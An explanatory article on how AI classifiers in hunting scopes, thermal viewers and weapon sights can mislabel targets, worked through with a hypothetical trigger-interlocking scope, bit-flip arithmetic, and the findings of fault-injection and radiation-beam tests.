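# Failures of AI classifiers in hunting scopes, weapons and sensors, and how they are detected

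## What does the AI in a scope, a weapon or a sensor do, and how can it fail?

The AI in a hunting optic or weapon sight is often an image classifier, a small neural network that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "person" or "deer". A chip inside the device computes the label through millions of multiplications and additions. In some products the label only appears on a display. In others the vision software controls a mechanism that delays or blocks the shot, so a wrong output can affect whether the weapon fires.

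A classifier can give a wrong output for two separate reasons. A hardware fault can corrupt a number that the network depends on, for instance when a memory cell changes from 0 to 1. The network can also give the wrong label when the hardware is working correctly. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes home security cameras that tagged people as bears and turkeys, almost certainly without any hardware fault.

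### Optics that put a name to what is in view

Swarovski Optik, an Austrian maker of binoculars and rifle scopes, launched its AX Visio binoculars in January 2024. The user points them at a bird or other animal and presses a button, and they identify the species about five seconds later. The AI runs on a chip in the binoculars and needs no internet connection, according to Domus' *Marc Newson designs world’s first binoculars with bird recognition AI* (2024). Dezeen's *Marc Newson and Swarovski Optik create AI smart binoculars* reports that Swarovski says they can identify about 9,000 species and intends them mainly for birdwatchers but also for hunters.

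Some hand-held thermal viewers for hunters try to tell people from animals, where a mistake is more serious than confusing two warblers. Gunfinder's *Hunting with artificial intelligence* describes viewers from the Chinese company ThermTec that can pick out up to six animals or people at once and display an estimated distance to each. A German dealer's listing on VDB offers a thermal camera that sends the hunter an alert identifying an object as human or animal. The American company ATN advertises a thermal monocular that distinguishes between animal species, humans and "heat clutter", but ATN's *Best AI-Powered Thermal Imaging Systems for the Future of Hunting 2025* is marketing and gives no error rate.

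When makers publish an accuracy figure, it is their own. The Hong Kong startup ScoPix claims up to 98 percent accuracy for its night-vision binoculars, but New Atlas expects real-world reliability to vary (*NV binoculars identify the creatures lurking in the dark*). The German optics company ZEISS is more cautious about the classifier for its trail cameras, which hunters leave in the woods to photograph passing animals. Its labels always read "possible wolf" or "possible jackal", even when the picture is clear. ZEISS's *Improving Species Differentiation in Trail Camera AI* (2026) attributes this caution to low light, motion blur and animals half hidden by vegetation, and to the company's view that overconfidence is a bigger risk than uncertainty.

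None of these products is a riflescope. The "smart" riflescopes in Rifle Configurator's *Best Rifle Scopes at SHOT Show 2026* (2026) mostly measure distance, air pressure, temperature and angle, and compute where to aim. The article does not describe any that label the target.

### Sights that time the shot, and a launcher that blocks it

Fire-control sights act later, between the shooter's decision and the shot. TrackingPoint presented an early one for civilians in 2012, on a line of three rifles that included a hunting model. The shooter marks a target through the scope and pulls the trigger, and the rifle fires when the aim lines up with the mark. According to Popular Science's *‘Intelligent’ Rifle Lets You Pre-Tag Your Target, Then Fire When Ready*, the scope prevents the shot until then, but according to *Precision-Guided Firearm (PGF) System*, the trigger only becomes heavier while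 the aim is off. This difference matters if the computer is wrong, because a heavier trigger still leaves the shooter some control over the shot.

The SMASH 2000L, also sold as the SMASH 3000, is the current military example. Its Israeli maker, Smart Shooter, sells it mainly as a defence against small drones. *AUSA 2023* (Wasserbly, 2023) describes how image processing finds a possible target and draws a box around it in the sight, and the shooter locks on with a switch on the rifle. The shooter then pulls and holds the trigger. According to *SMASH2000* (Gramegna, 2026), the onboard computer keeps comparing where the barrel points with where the target will be when the bullet arrives, and releases the shot when the two agree. A British soldier who demonstrated the sight to Janes gave much the same account.

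Armies are buying rifle-mounted smart scopes in quantity. Britain ordered 500. *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026) covers a $10.7 million US Army contract that Smart Shooter announced in May 2026. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports a later contract with the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, worth up to $150 million.

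The performance figures again come from the maker. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), a datasheet, reports "sample test results" of 80 percent first-round hits on moving targets at 100 metres, and Gramegna cites a company figure of 95 percent. Both figures measure hits, not whether the shooter locked on to the right target, and the hit calculation is the same for a paper silhouette, a person or a quadcopter. A Smart Shooter executive told Schogol that the user identifies the target, with or without help from the detection software, and that SMASH then tracks it and times the shot.

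The FN Smart ProtectoR-303T uses image recognition for the opposite purpose, to prevent a shot. It is a compressed-air launcher from the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal that fires "less-lethal" projectiles, meant to stop a person without killing. The Debrief's *This Breakthrough AI Smart Gun is Designed to Save Lives* cites a 2017 medical literature review that counted at least 53 deaths from such projectiles since 1990, and reports that strikes to the head and neck caused most of the severe injuries and permanent disabilities.

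FN Herstal's *FN SMART PROTECTOR®* describes the company's own system, in which a camera on the launcher detects human heads and software draws a safety zone around each one. If the launcher points into that zone, the operator gets a warning tone and a light. If it stays pointed there, the trigger locks until the launcher points elsewhere. FN America's *FN Smart ProtectoR® FN 303® Tactical* adds that an electro-mechanical impulse blocks the trigger. FN Herstal claims that the camera recognises masked and partly hidden heads from every side within 100 milliseconds. The company says that outside laboratories have validated the design, but it gives no figure for how often the camera misses a head.

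SMASH and the FN launcher therefore have opposite defaults. In its assisted mode, SMASH blocks the shot until the computer finds a firing solution, while the FN launcher allows the shot unless the camera detects a head. If the vision software detects nothing, then by the makers' descriptions a SMASH rifle in assisted mode will not fire, and the FN launcher will fire as if it had no camera.

### The example scope

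No product described above connects a person-or-animal label to the trigger of a hunting rifle, so this section uses a hypothetical one, the example scope, to quantify the problem. It has a thermal camera and a network with 3 million weights, the numbers learned in training. Each weight takes up 8 bits of memory, for a total of 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. The network assigns one of three labels: person, game animal or other.

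The scope comes in two versions. Version A only shows the hunter the label. Version B also has an interlock that blocks the trigger when the network reports a person. Both versions accept a label only if the network gives it a score of at least 50 percent. If no label reaches that threshold, the display stays blank and Version B leaves the trigger free, though a designer could just as well choose to block it.

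### One image, from heat to label

A thermal camera forms its image from the long-wave infrared radiation that every object gives off, even in complete darkness (ZEISS, *Thermal imaging technology in a nutshell*). A front lens focuses the radiation on a microbolometer, a grid of tiny elements whose electrical resistance changes as they warm up. One ThermTec viewer has a 640 by 512 grid, so each image starts as 327,680 readings.

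A thermal image can mislead a hunter before any AI is involved. The thermal-optics brand Nocpix gives the example of a hunter at dusk who notices a bright, deer-sized shape by a fence. The shape, which never moves, is a steel post that has stored the day's heat and appears on the screen with a glowing halo around it.

In the next step, preprocessing, the processor evens out differences between the sensor elements, rescales the brightness and shrinks the image to the network's input size. The network's first layer then multiplies these brightness values by its weights and adds up the products. The results, called activations, are specific to the current image and become the input to the next layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers to larger shapes.

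The weights stay the same from image to image. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over many labelled pictures until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. A machine-learning researcher at ZEISS describes the company's animal recognition this way and says the training pictures come from places where people hunt.

The last layer produces one number per class, the class score. A real network would combine hundreds of activations at this point, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that the camera points at a person and that the two activations are 2.0 and 1.0:

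| Class | Weights × activations | Class score | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.2 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 | 3.0 | 69% |
| Game animal | 0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 1.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Other | 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.5 | 6% |

Softmax is the formula behind the last column. It turns the scores $z_i$ into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^{3.0}$ is 20.09, $e^{2.0}$ is 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ is 1.65. They add up to about 29.12, and 20.09 divided by 29.12 is 0.69, or 69 percent. The formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right 69 times in 100 when it outputs 69 percent, although these shares look like probabilities and people read them that way.

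The last step is the threshold. Since 69 percent is above 50, the display shows "person", and Version B blocks the trigger.

### Fault, error and failure

A single flipped bit in memory can change the first weight for "game animal" from its trained value of 0.5 to 1.5. The score for "game animal" then rises from 2.0 to 4.0, and softmax gives 72 percent for game animal, 26 percent for person and 2 percent for other. The display shows "game animal" while the camera points at a person, and in Version B the trigger moves freely.

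Engineers distinguish the fault, the error and the failure in such a chain. The fault is the physical or design cause, here the memory cell. The error is the resulting wrong value inside the device, here the weight of 1.5 and the score of 4.0 that follows from it. The failure is the device's wrong output, a person labeled as a deer. A fault often doesn't lead to a failure. If the first activation had been zero, the corrupted weight would have been multiplied by zero and changed nothing. If the weight had moved only from 0.5 to 0.52, the score would have been 2.04 and the label would still have been "person".

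If the memory cell is undamaged, the flip is a soft error, which disappears when the device writes the correct value back. A permanent fault keeps producing wrong values until someone replaces the part. In either case, the scope in the example showed a wrong result as a normal one, without crashing or displaying a warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

A model error can occur even when every part is working. Suppose the person is crouching in brush in a thick jacket that hides most of their body heat, and the training pictures contained hardly anyone like that. The network may still output 72 percent for "game animal", even though every weight is exactly as training left it and every multiplication is correct. The hunter sees the same screen as before and can't tell which of the two failures has happened.

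Soft errors and model errors have to be caught and fixed in different ways, though. Reloading the weights from a clean copy fixes a soft error but not a model error. A second, identical chip running alongside would give a different output from the corrupted one, but it would make the same model error. A soft error also affects only one scope, perhaps for only an afternoon, while a model error affects every scope with the same weights and recurs whenever a similar picture appears.

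### Two wrong answers with different costs

Labelling a person as game is a dangerous misclassification, meaning a wrong label that could lead to harm. In Version A it may reassure a hunter who was in doubt, and in Version B it also keeps the interlock from acting. If game is labelled as a person, the hunter normally just loses a shot, but this can matter if the animal is wounded and needs a second bullet, or is a boar charging the hunter.

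A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures, including 20 of people, and it labels those 20 as game and the rest correctly. It is right 980 times, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy.

A designer can set the threshold to reflect how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is a person, $C_m$ how bad it is to leave the trigger free when the target is a person, and $C_b$ how bad it is to block the trigger when it is not. Blocking is the better choice when $p \cdot C_m$ is larger than $(1-p) \cdot C_b$. If both mistakes are equally bad, blocking is better when $p$ is above 50 percent, so the example scope's 50 percent threshold is right only if shooting a person is no worse than losing a deer. If $C_m$ is 1,000 times $C_b$, blocking is better when $p$ is above 1 in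 1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

Any threshold up to 26 percent would have blocked the trigger in the corrupted example above. But the calculation assumes that the softmax shares are accurate probabilities. A scope that locks the trigger at 0.1 percent would also probably lock it for so many deer that few hunters would keep using the scope.

A search of news coverage found no injury traced to an AI scope that misclassified its target. This is weak evidence that the scopes are safe, because a news search does not cover accident records or AI incident databases, and an accident report may not mention what the scope displayed. The OECD's incident database does have an entry on SMASH, *British Army Deploys AI-Enabled SMASH Tech to Target Drones* (2024), but the stated reason for including it is the system's use in military operations, and the entry describes no injury from a wrong label.

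## How can one flipped bit change the classifier's answer?

A flipped bit changes the classifier's answer when it alters some number enough to give another class the highest score. Most flips change the number too little to do that, or a later step of the calculation removes their effect.

### What makes a bit flip

Cosmic rays are the best-known cause of flipped bits. These fast particles from space hit the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons that reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can disturb a circuit only indirectly, by striking an atomic nucleus in the chip and releasing charged fragments that leave free charge along their path. A memory cell switches from 0 to 1, or back, when it collects more than a minimum amount of this charge, which Rauch, in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, calls the critical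 charge. Neutrons are the main source of these flips on Earth, according to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025). Traces of radioactive material in the chip can also flip bits.

Most radiation errors occur in memory. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports 18,786 errors in memory and 13 in the processor cores from a neutron-beam test of one processor chip. One particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, and *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes in its simulations that about a third of strikes flip more than one bit.

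Low voltage flips bits even when no particle hits the memory. Designers of battery-powered devices like to lower the supply voltage so that memory uses less energy. But manufacturing leaves slight differences between memory cells, and the weakest ones fail first as the voltage drops. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) presents measurements from 32 small memory arrays in which the share of wrong bits rose exponentially as the voltage fell.

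Heat and age cause errors in the arithmetic by making transistors slower. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how a transistor's threshold voltage, roughly the voltage at which it switches on, creeps up by about 50 millivolts over ten years of use. High temperatures speed this up. Each step of a calculation has to finish before the next tick of the chip's clock, and a step that finishes late can leave a wrong value behind. The delay depends on how far the supply voltage $V_{dd}$ exceeds the threshold voltage $V_{th}$:

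$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{1}{V_{dd}-V_{th}}$$

Suppose the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.35 volts. With a supply of 0.8 volts, the difference between supply and threshold shrinks from 0.50 to 0.45 volts and the delay grows by 11 percent. With a supply of 0.6 volts, the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25 volts and the delay grows by 20 percent. An old chip may therefore calculate correctly at full voltage but make errors in a power-saving mode. Designers allow for ageing by leaving spare time in each clock cycle, but this makes the chip slower even when it is new.

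*Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, sorts hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault is a one-off disturbance, such as a neutron strike, that causes a soft error without damaging the hardware. A permanent fault is lasting damage, such as a memory cell stuck at 1. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often because of a loose connection or an ageing part that makes errors only when hot.

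Low-voltage errors can look like soft errors, but *BERRY* (2023) notes that at a given voltage they recur in the same cells at every read and write. Raising the voltage clears them, but rewriting the value doesn't. A scope with this fault might mislabel animals when its battery is nearly empty, then work perfectly on the repair bench. A fault can also stay hidden until a chip ages. Meta (2025) reports that a chip in its data centres may start to miscalculate only after months of use, and that silent errors now affect about one device in a thousand there, far more than cosmic rays do. That rate comes from large, dense processors and may not hold for the small chip in a scope.

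### The number 0.15 in two formats

The damage from a flip depends on how the chip writes its numbers. Take a weight of 0.15. In 32-bit floating point, the usual format for training, a number consists of a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 significand bits. It works like scientific notation with powers of two. The significand holds the digits and the exponent sets the size, so 0.15 is 1.2 × 2⁻³. The format adds 127 to every exponent to avoid negative ones, and the chip therefore stores −3 as 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits adds 128:

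$$1.2 \times 2^{124-127} = 0.15 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1.2 \times 2^{252-127} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{37}$$

Small devices often use 8-bit integers instead, as the example scope does. The chip stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a fixed step. With a step of 0.01, it stores a weight of 0.15 as 15, or 00001111. In this scheme, called two's complement, the first bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the first bit of 15 gives −128 + 15 = −113, so the weight becomes −1.13.

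| Format | Flipped bit | 0.15 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest significand bit | 0.15000002 |
| | Highest significand bit | 0.2125 |
| | Lowest exponent bit | 0.30 |
| | Second-highest exponent bit | 8.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| | Highest exponent bit | 5.1 × 10³⁷ |
| | Sign bit | −0.15 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | Bit worth 1 | 0.14 |
| | Bit worth 16 | 0.31 |
| | Bit worth 64 | 0.79 |
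| | Sign bit | −1.13 |

(The jump from 0.5 to 1.5 in the previous section needs a coarser step of 1/64. The chip then stores 0.5 as 32, and flipping the bit worth 64 gives 96, or 1.5.)

In floating point, one flipped bit can also turn a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the result of impossible calculations such as zero divided by zero. The exponent bits of these weights are 01111111, so flipping the highest bit makes all eight bits 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, explain that a NaN spreads because any sum or product that includes one is also NaN.

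In a floating-point version of the example scope, one NaN score would make all three softmax shares NaN. A comparison such as "is this at least 50 percent?" is false for NaN, so no label would pass the threshold. The display would stay blank, and Version B would leave the trigger free.

The 8-bit format has no infinity and no NaN. With a step of 0.01, a single flip can move a weight by 1.28 at most, instead of by 10³⁷. This is still half of the weight's whole range, as *SANAI* (2026) points out, and in a typical layer most weights are much closer to zero than that. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives a formula for the average damage when each bit has the same small chance $p$ of flipping. If $p$ is tiny, the expected squared error in a neuron's sum, with weights measured in integer steps, is approximately

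$$E[(y'-y)^2] \approx p \cdot \frac{4^B-1}{3} \cdot \sum_i x_i^2$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per weight and the $x_i$ are the neuron's inputs. For 8 bits the fraction equals 21,845, and the sign bit alone accounts for 16,384 of it, or three quarters. One in eight of the example scope's 24 million weight bits is a sign bit.

An 8-bit network also contains some longer numbers, since designers usually keep the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, in 32 bits. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues flipped bits in an 8-bit network for road scenes, errors in the upper bits of these biases caused most of the damage to its output, while errors in the weights had little effect.

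### From one weight to the wrong label

We can follow the flip from 0.15 to −1.13 to the display by putting two neurons in front of the last layer from the previous section. Both neurons receive the inputs 2.0 and 5.0 from an earlier layer. (Activations have their own step, so they can exceed 1.27.) The first neuron has weights of 0.15 and 0.34, and the second has 0.50 and 0.20. Both then apply ReLU, a common rule that replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive results unchanged.

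On working hardware, the first neuron computes 0.15 × 2.0 + 0.34 × 5.0 = 2.0, and the second also gets 2.0. After the flip, the first neuron computes −1.13 × 2.0 + 0.34 × 5.0 = −0.56, which ReLU turns into zero.

| | Weight 0.15 | Weight −1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron after ReLU | 2.0 | 0 |
| Second neuron after ReLU | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score for "person" | 1.2 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 3.6 | 1.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 |
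| Score for "game animal" | 0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 3.0 | 0.5 × 0 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 |
| Score for "other" | 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 |
| Display | Person, 62% | Game animal, 59% |

Both scores fall, but "person" falls further because it depends mostly on the first neuron. Nothing in the final numbers looks odd, because a share of 59 percent is about what the scope shows for many real deer.

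The error can also unblock the trigger even when the display shows no wrong label. If the second neuron's activation had been 1.0 instead of 2.0, "game animal" would still have ranked highest after the flip, but with only 46 percent. The display would have gone blank, and Version B would have stopped blocking the shot.

A larger numerical error isn't always more dangerous, because it can be easier to notice. In floating point, a flipped bit could change the same weight to 5.1 × 10³⁷, and the first neuron's activation would then be about 10³⁸. Since that neuron raises the score for "person", the scope would label nearly everything a person, including deer and fence posts, and the hunter would soon notice. An equally large activation in the second neuron would make the scope label nearly everything "game animal", and a hunter who mostly looks at deer might take much longer to notice.

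### How a flip disappears on the way

ReLU blocks many errors because it turns every negative sum into zero. If a sum is negative both before and after a flip, the next layer receives zero either way. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flipped exponent bit changes −9 to −2,304 and the next layer still receives zero. ReLU does not block the error when a flip moves a sum from positive to negative, as in the example above, or makes a positive sum larger.

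Pooling can hide errors too. A max-pooling layer shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Suppose a block contains 0.15, 0.40, 0.90 and 1.10. The layer passes on 1.10, and it still does if an error changes 0.15 to 0.79. But if a flip of the bit worth 32 raises 0.90 to 1.22, the layer passes on 1.22 instead. Max-pooling therefore removes errors that lower a value, unless they hit the largest value in the block, but it always passes on a value like 5.1 × 10³⁷.

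Rounding and clipping can limit the effect of a flipped bit in the middle of a calculation. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated an 8-bit AI chip that adds up products in a 32-bit register. The chip then divides the total by a power of two, rounds it, and clips it to the range from −128 to 127. If the divisor is 1,024, a flip of the bit worth 32 changes the result by 0.03, which rounding usually removes. A flip of the bit worth about a billion changes the result by about a million, but clipping reduces it to 127, so the activation is wrong but no larger than a correct one could be.

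An error that survives all this still has to change which class scores highest. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) defines the margin as the highest class score minus the second highest, and shows that the label changes only if an error eliminates the whole margin. In the worked example, the margin was narrow, at 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6.

If the camera points at another person, whose inputs are 1.0 and 10.0, the faulty weight lowers the first neuron's activation from 3.55 to 2.27, while the second's stays at 2.5. The score for "person" falls from 5.76 to 4.22 and the score for "game animal" from 4.28 to 3.64. The margin shrinks from 1.49 to 0.59, but the display still shows "person", with 63 percent. The same fault therefore produces a wrong label for one person and a correct one for another. People who are hard to recognise, such as those half hidden by brush, are likely to have the narrowest margins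 and so the least protection from a hardware fault.

### Why the location of the flip matters

If a weight is corrupted in memory, the network uses the wrong value for every image until the device reloads the weights. At 30 images per second, that affects the processing of 1,800 images a minute, though not all of them will get a wrong label. The display may switch between "person" and "game animal" as the view changes, and a hunter could easily mistake this for the network's ordinary errors. Many chips also copy weights from memory into small registers just before using them. A flip in a register lasts only until the chip loads the next weight into it.

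A corrupted activation affects only one image, because the network computes new activations for the next one. *AFarePart* (2025) lists noisy connections, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference as causes. In Version A, a wrong label that lasts a thirtieth of a second is barely visible. In Version B, the trigger is free to move for the same time, which matters only if the hunter is already pulling it.

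Some of the registers that hold these short-lived values are far more sensitive than others. In simulations by Jonckers and colleagues, flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the label, while flips in the accumulators changed it in up to 25 to 30 percent of cases for two of the three networks. An accumulator has higher bits to flip, and it holds its running total for longer as it adds new products.

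The step of 0.01, or scale factor, is itself a stored number, and it applies to a whole group of weights, often all those that feed one neuron or one class score. Suppose the chip stores the step for the "game animal" score in floating point, and a flip of the lowest exponent bit doubles it to 0.02. In the worked example with sound weights, the "game animal" score would rise from 3.0 to 6.0 while "person" stayed at 3.6, and the display would show "game animal" with 91 percent. If all three classes shared one step, doubling it would double all three scores and leave their order unchanged.

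A bit can also flip in the processor's instructions, in memory addresses, or in the control registers that hold settings such as the number of layers to run. This often crashes the program, because the processor tries to run an instruction that doesn't exist or use an address it isn't allowed to access. A crash is easy to notice unless the screen freezes with the last label still showing. Sometimes the program keeps running but skips a layer or reads the wrong block of weights. The scores then have little to do with the image, but softmax still converts them into percentages that add up to 100.

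### Robust, ranging and vulnerable bits

Zheng and colleagues' system for protecting networks from memory errors divides the bits of a number into three groups. Flipping a robust bit doesn't affect the network's result. Flipping a ranging bit pushes the number outside its allowed range, so a simple comparison reveals the error. Flipping a vulnerable bit produces a wrong but plausible number, which the device can detect only by repeating the calculation.

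The paper's example is a 32-bit activation that always lies between 0.15 and 0.26. Every number in that range begins with the same eight bits, 00111110, which are the sign bit and the first seven exponent bits. These are the ranging bits. The ninth bit is 0 for numbers below 0.25 and 1 for numbers at or above it, so its correct value depends on the image.

The remaining 23 bits form the significand. Zheng and colleagues count one of these as robust if flipping it changes the number by less than 0.00001, which makes the last nine bits robust throughout the range. Since eight bits are ranging and nine are robust, the other 15 of the 32 are vulnerable. For example, flipping the highest significand bit turns 0.15 into 0.2125, a normal value for this activation.

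The rule for the ninth bit is stricter than necessary here. Flipping that bit doubles or halves the number, so 0.15 becomes 0.30 and 0.26 becomes 0.13. For this range, every such result falls outside the limits, so comparing the number directly with them would catch the error.

The next layer can make more bits robust. If a number is always negative and goes straight into ReLU, only its sign bit matters, because ReLU turns every negative number into zero. In ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, the analysis by Zheng and colleagues marked 76.5 percent of all weight bits as robust. A check of every bit found that none of these were marked wrongly, and that about one bit in eight was not robust. These figures apply only to single flips, and several flips that are harmless on their own can together cause a wrong label.

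In a scope that uses 8-bit integers, a flipped bit can't cause the enormous errors of floating point, but a larger share of the bits can produce a wrong value that looks normal. With a step of 0.01, activations between 0.15 and 0.26 are stored as whole numbers from 15 to 26. These numbers share only their first three bits, which are the ranging bits. No bit is robust, because even the smallest possible change is 0.01, a thousand times the limit for a robust bit. The other five bits are therefore vulnerable.

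## What have fault-injection and radiation tests found?

Most random bit flips leave a classifier's label unchanged. When researchers at the University of Iowa flipped random bits in 30 image classifiers, fewer than 4 percent of the flips changed the label, but the new labels were often badly wrong. Many tests report only an average over thousands of pictures, which hides this kind of damage.

Engineers run these tests in two main ways. In fault injection, they deliberately change bits in a test copy of the system and observe what happens. In a beam test, they expose the running chip to a particle beam, which disturbs it at random places.

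### How a fault-injection campaign works

Engineers first choose a fault model, the kind of fault they want to imitate, such as one flipped bit in one weight. They run the fault-free network on a set of pictures and save its outputs, called the "golden" predictions. Then they corrupt one bit, run the same pictures again, compare the new outputs with the saved ones, restore the bit and move on to the next.

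Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, sort the results into three classes. A fault is masked if the output stays exactly the same. It is safe if the top class's score changes by less than 5 percent, and unsafe if that score changes more or another class gets the highest score. This rule would not suit the example scope. If a bit flip lowered the score for "person" from 52 to 49.5 percent, the fault would count as safe, but the display would go blank and Version B would stop blocking the trigger.

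Testing every bit is rarely practical. The example scope has 24 million weight bits, so testing each one on 1,000 pictures would take 24 billion runs, or about 25 years at 30 images per second. Engineers therefore test a random sample. Ruospo and colleagues injected about 9,600 faults into most layers, which was enough to estimate the share of unsafe faults to within one percentage point. However, they used only 37 pictures of handwritten digits for one network and seven photographs for the other.

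The choice of test pictures can change the result a lot. Some faults did more damage on a photograph crowded with horses, in which the faulty network detected a single sheep. In the chip simulations by Jonckers and colleagues, bit flips in the most sensitive registers changed at most about 2.5 percent of labels when a small network read handwritten digits, but up to 30 percent when nearly the same network classified colour photographs. Without faults, the networks got 99 percent of the digits right but only 71 percent of the photographs, so the winning label probably had a narrower margin on the photographs. A scope maker that tests only with clear pictures of deer in open fields could get a good result that doesn't hold for a person in brush.

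Results also depend on which faults are injected. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) tested vision transformers, a newer type of image network, but excluded flips of the highest exponent bit because they so often produce infinity or NaN. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of flips rose, even without these flips, which cause the largest numerical errors.

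### What a beam test adds

Software fault injection can change only the values a program can access, while a neutron beam hits the whole chip, including its control circuits and hidden registers. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues tested graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, in neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The beams delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. An hour in the beam therefore exposes a chip to as many neutrons as roughly 110,000 years of ordinary use at sea level.

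This makes it possible to estimate a failure rate. Engineers state it in FIT, short for failures in time, the expected number of failures per billion hours of operation:

$$\text{FIT} = \frac{\text{failures seen in the beam}}{\text{neutrons per cm}^2} \times 13 \times 10^9$$

Suppose a chip gives ten wrong labels in eight hours of beam time, during which about 10¹¹ neutrons pass through each square centimetre. At sea level, that corresponds to 1.3 FIT (failures per billion hours), or one wrong label in about 770 million hours. The conversion works only if each error comes from a single strike, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs. In a beam test, engineers see the wrong output but not where in the chip the particle struck.

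A proton-beam test produced an error that would be hard to notice in a scope. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues ran an image classifier on a small computer board and showed it the same ten pictures in random order. None was a bird. In one block of 100 images, the classifier labelled the first 61 correctly and the other 39 "bird". The answers arrived at the usual speed, the program kept running, and neither the system log nor the power readings showed anything unusual. A short memory test also found nothing, but it covered only 0.5 percent of the memory.

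The 39 wrong answers lasted about 0.9 seconds. They ended when the test program reloaded the AI accelerator, as it did after every block, so nobody knows how long they would have continued. The test was meant for spacecraft, and its protons arrived at a far higher rate than particles do on the ground. The test shows what a silent error can look like from outside, but it doesn't measure how often a scope would have one.

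Memon and colleagues saw two such episodes of wrong answers and seven interruptions in which the program or the whole board stopped working. All nine happened with a wide beam that also covered the separate memory chip, not with a narrower beam aimed at the processor. The memory chip is an obvious possible cause, but the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so the test can't show which was responsible.

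Short tests can also miss rare faults. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a chip that classifies handwritten digits with a spiking neural network, which computes with brief pulses. The chip's accuracy stayed steady in neutron-beam runs of about 20 minutes but dropped suddenly in two of six runs that lasted about four hours. The drops may have come from faults outside the memory that the team's simulations covered. Unlike the example scope, the chip also kept adjusting its weights during the long runs.

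### When is a changed label dangerous?

A test that only counts changed labels gives the same weight to a deer labelled as an elk and a person labelled as a deer. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), the Iowa researchers who tested 30 classifiers, separated harmless from dangerous errors in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* and compared faulty hardware with sound hardware. Thirteen of the networks sorted pictures into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, twelve used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and five read German traffic signs. The comparison of dangerous errors covers the 25 CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks.

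The researchers judged which errors would be dangerous in a self-driving car. They put people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large outdoor objects such as houses into separate groups that are important to a driver. Household objects, small animals and trees went into less important groups. They counted an error as dangerous if the network confused two of the important groups or mistook something important for something unimportant.

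| Picture shows | Network's label | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Boy | Girl | No, the car reacts the same way |
| Boy | Car | Yes, the car may react wrongly |
| Boy | Flower | Yes, the car may not brake |
| Flower | Boy | No, the car is only too cautious |
| Flower | Spider | No, neither matters to the car |

They first ran each network without faults and sorted its errors by this rule. Then they injected 3,000 random faults, one per run, each flipping a single bit in the output of a random layer. They did this both for pictures the network normally got right and for pictures it normally got wrong.

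| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share of errors on sound hardware | About 20% | Under 10% |
| Dangerous share of labels changed by a flip | 37% on average | 26% on average |
| Increase reported by the researchers | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |

Laskar and colleagues summarise this as about 5 percent on sound hardware and up to 40 percent with faults. They are comparing a low figure for sound hardware with a high one for faulty hardware, and the averages in the table are closer together.

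These percentages are shares of wrong or changed labels, not rates of failure. A CIFAR-100 network that is right 76 percent of the time makes 2,400 errors on 10,000 pictures without any fault. If 20 percent of those are dangerous, it makes 480 dangerous errors. If one bit flipped during every picture and 1.5 percent of the flips changed the label, 150 labels would change, and 37 percent of those changes, or about 55, would be dangerous. Faults would therefore cause far fewer dangerous errors than the network makes by itself, even at this flip rate, which is much higher than the real one.

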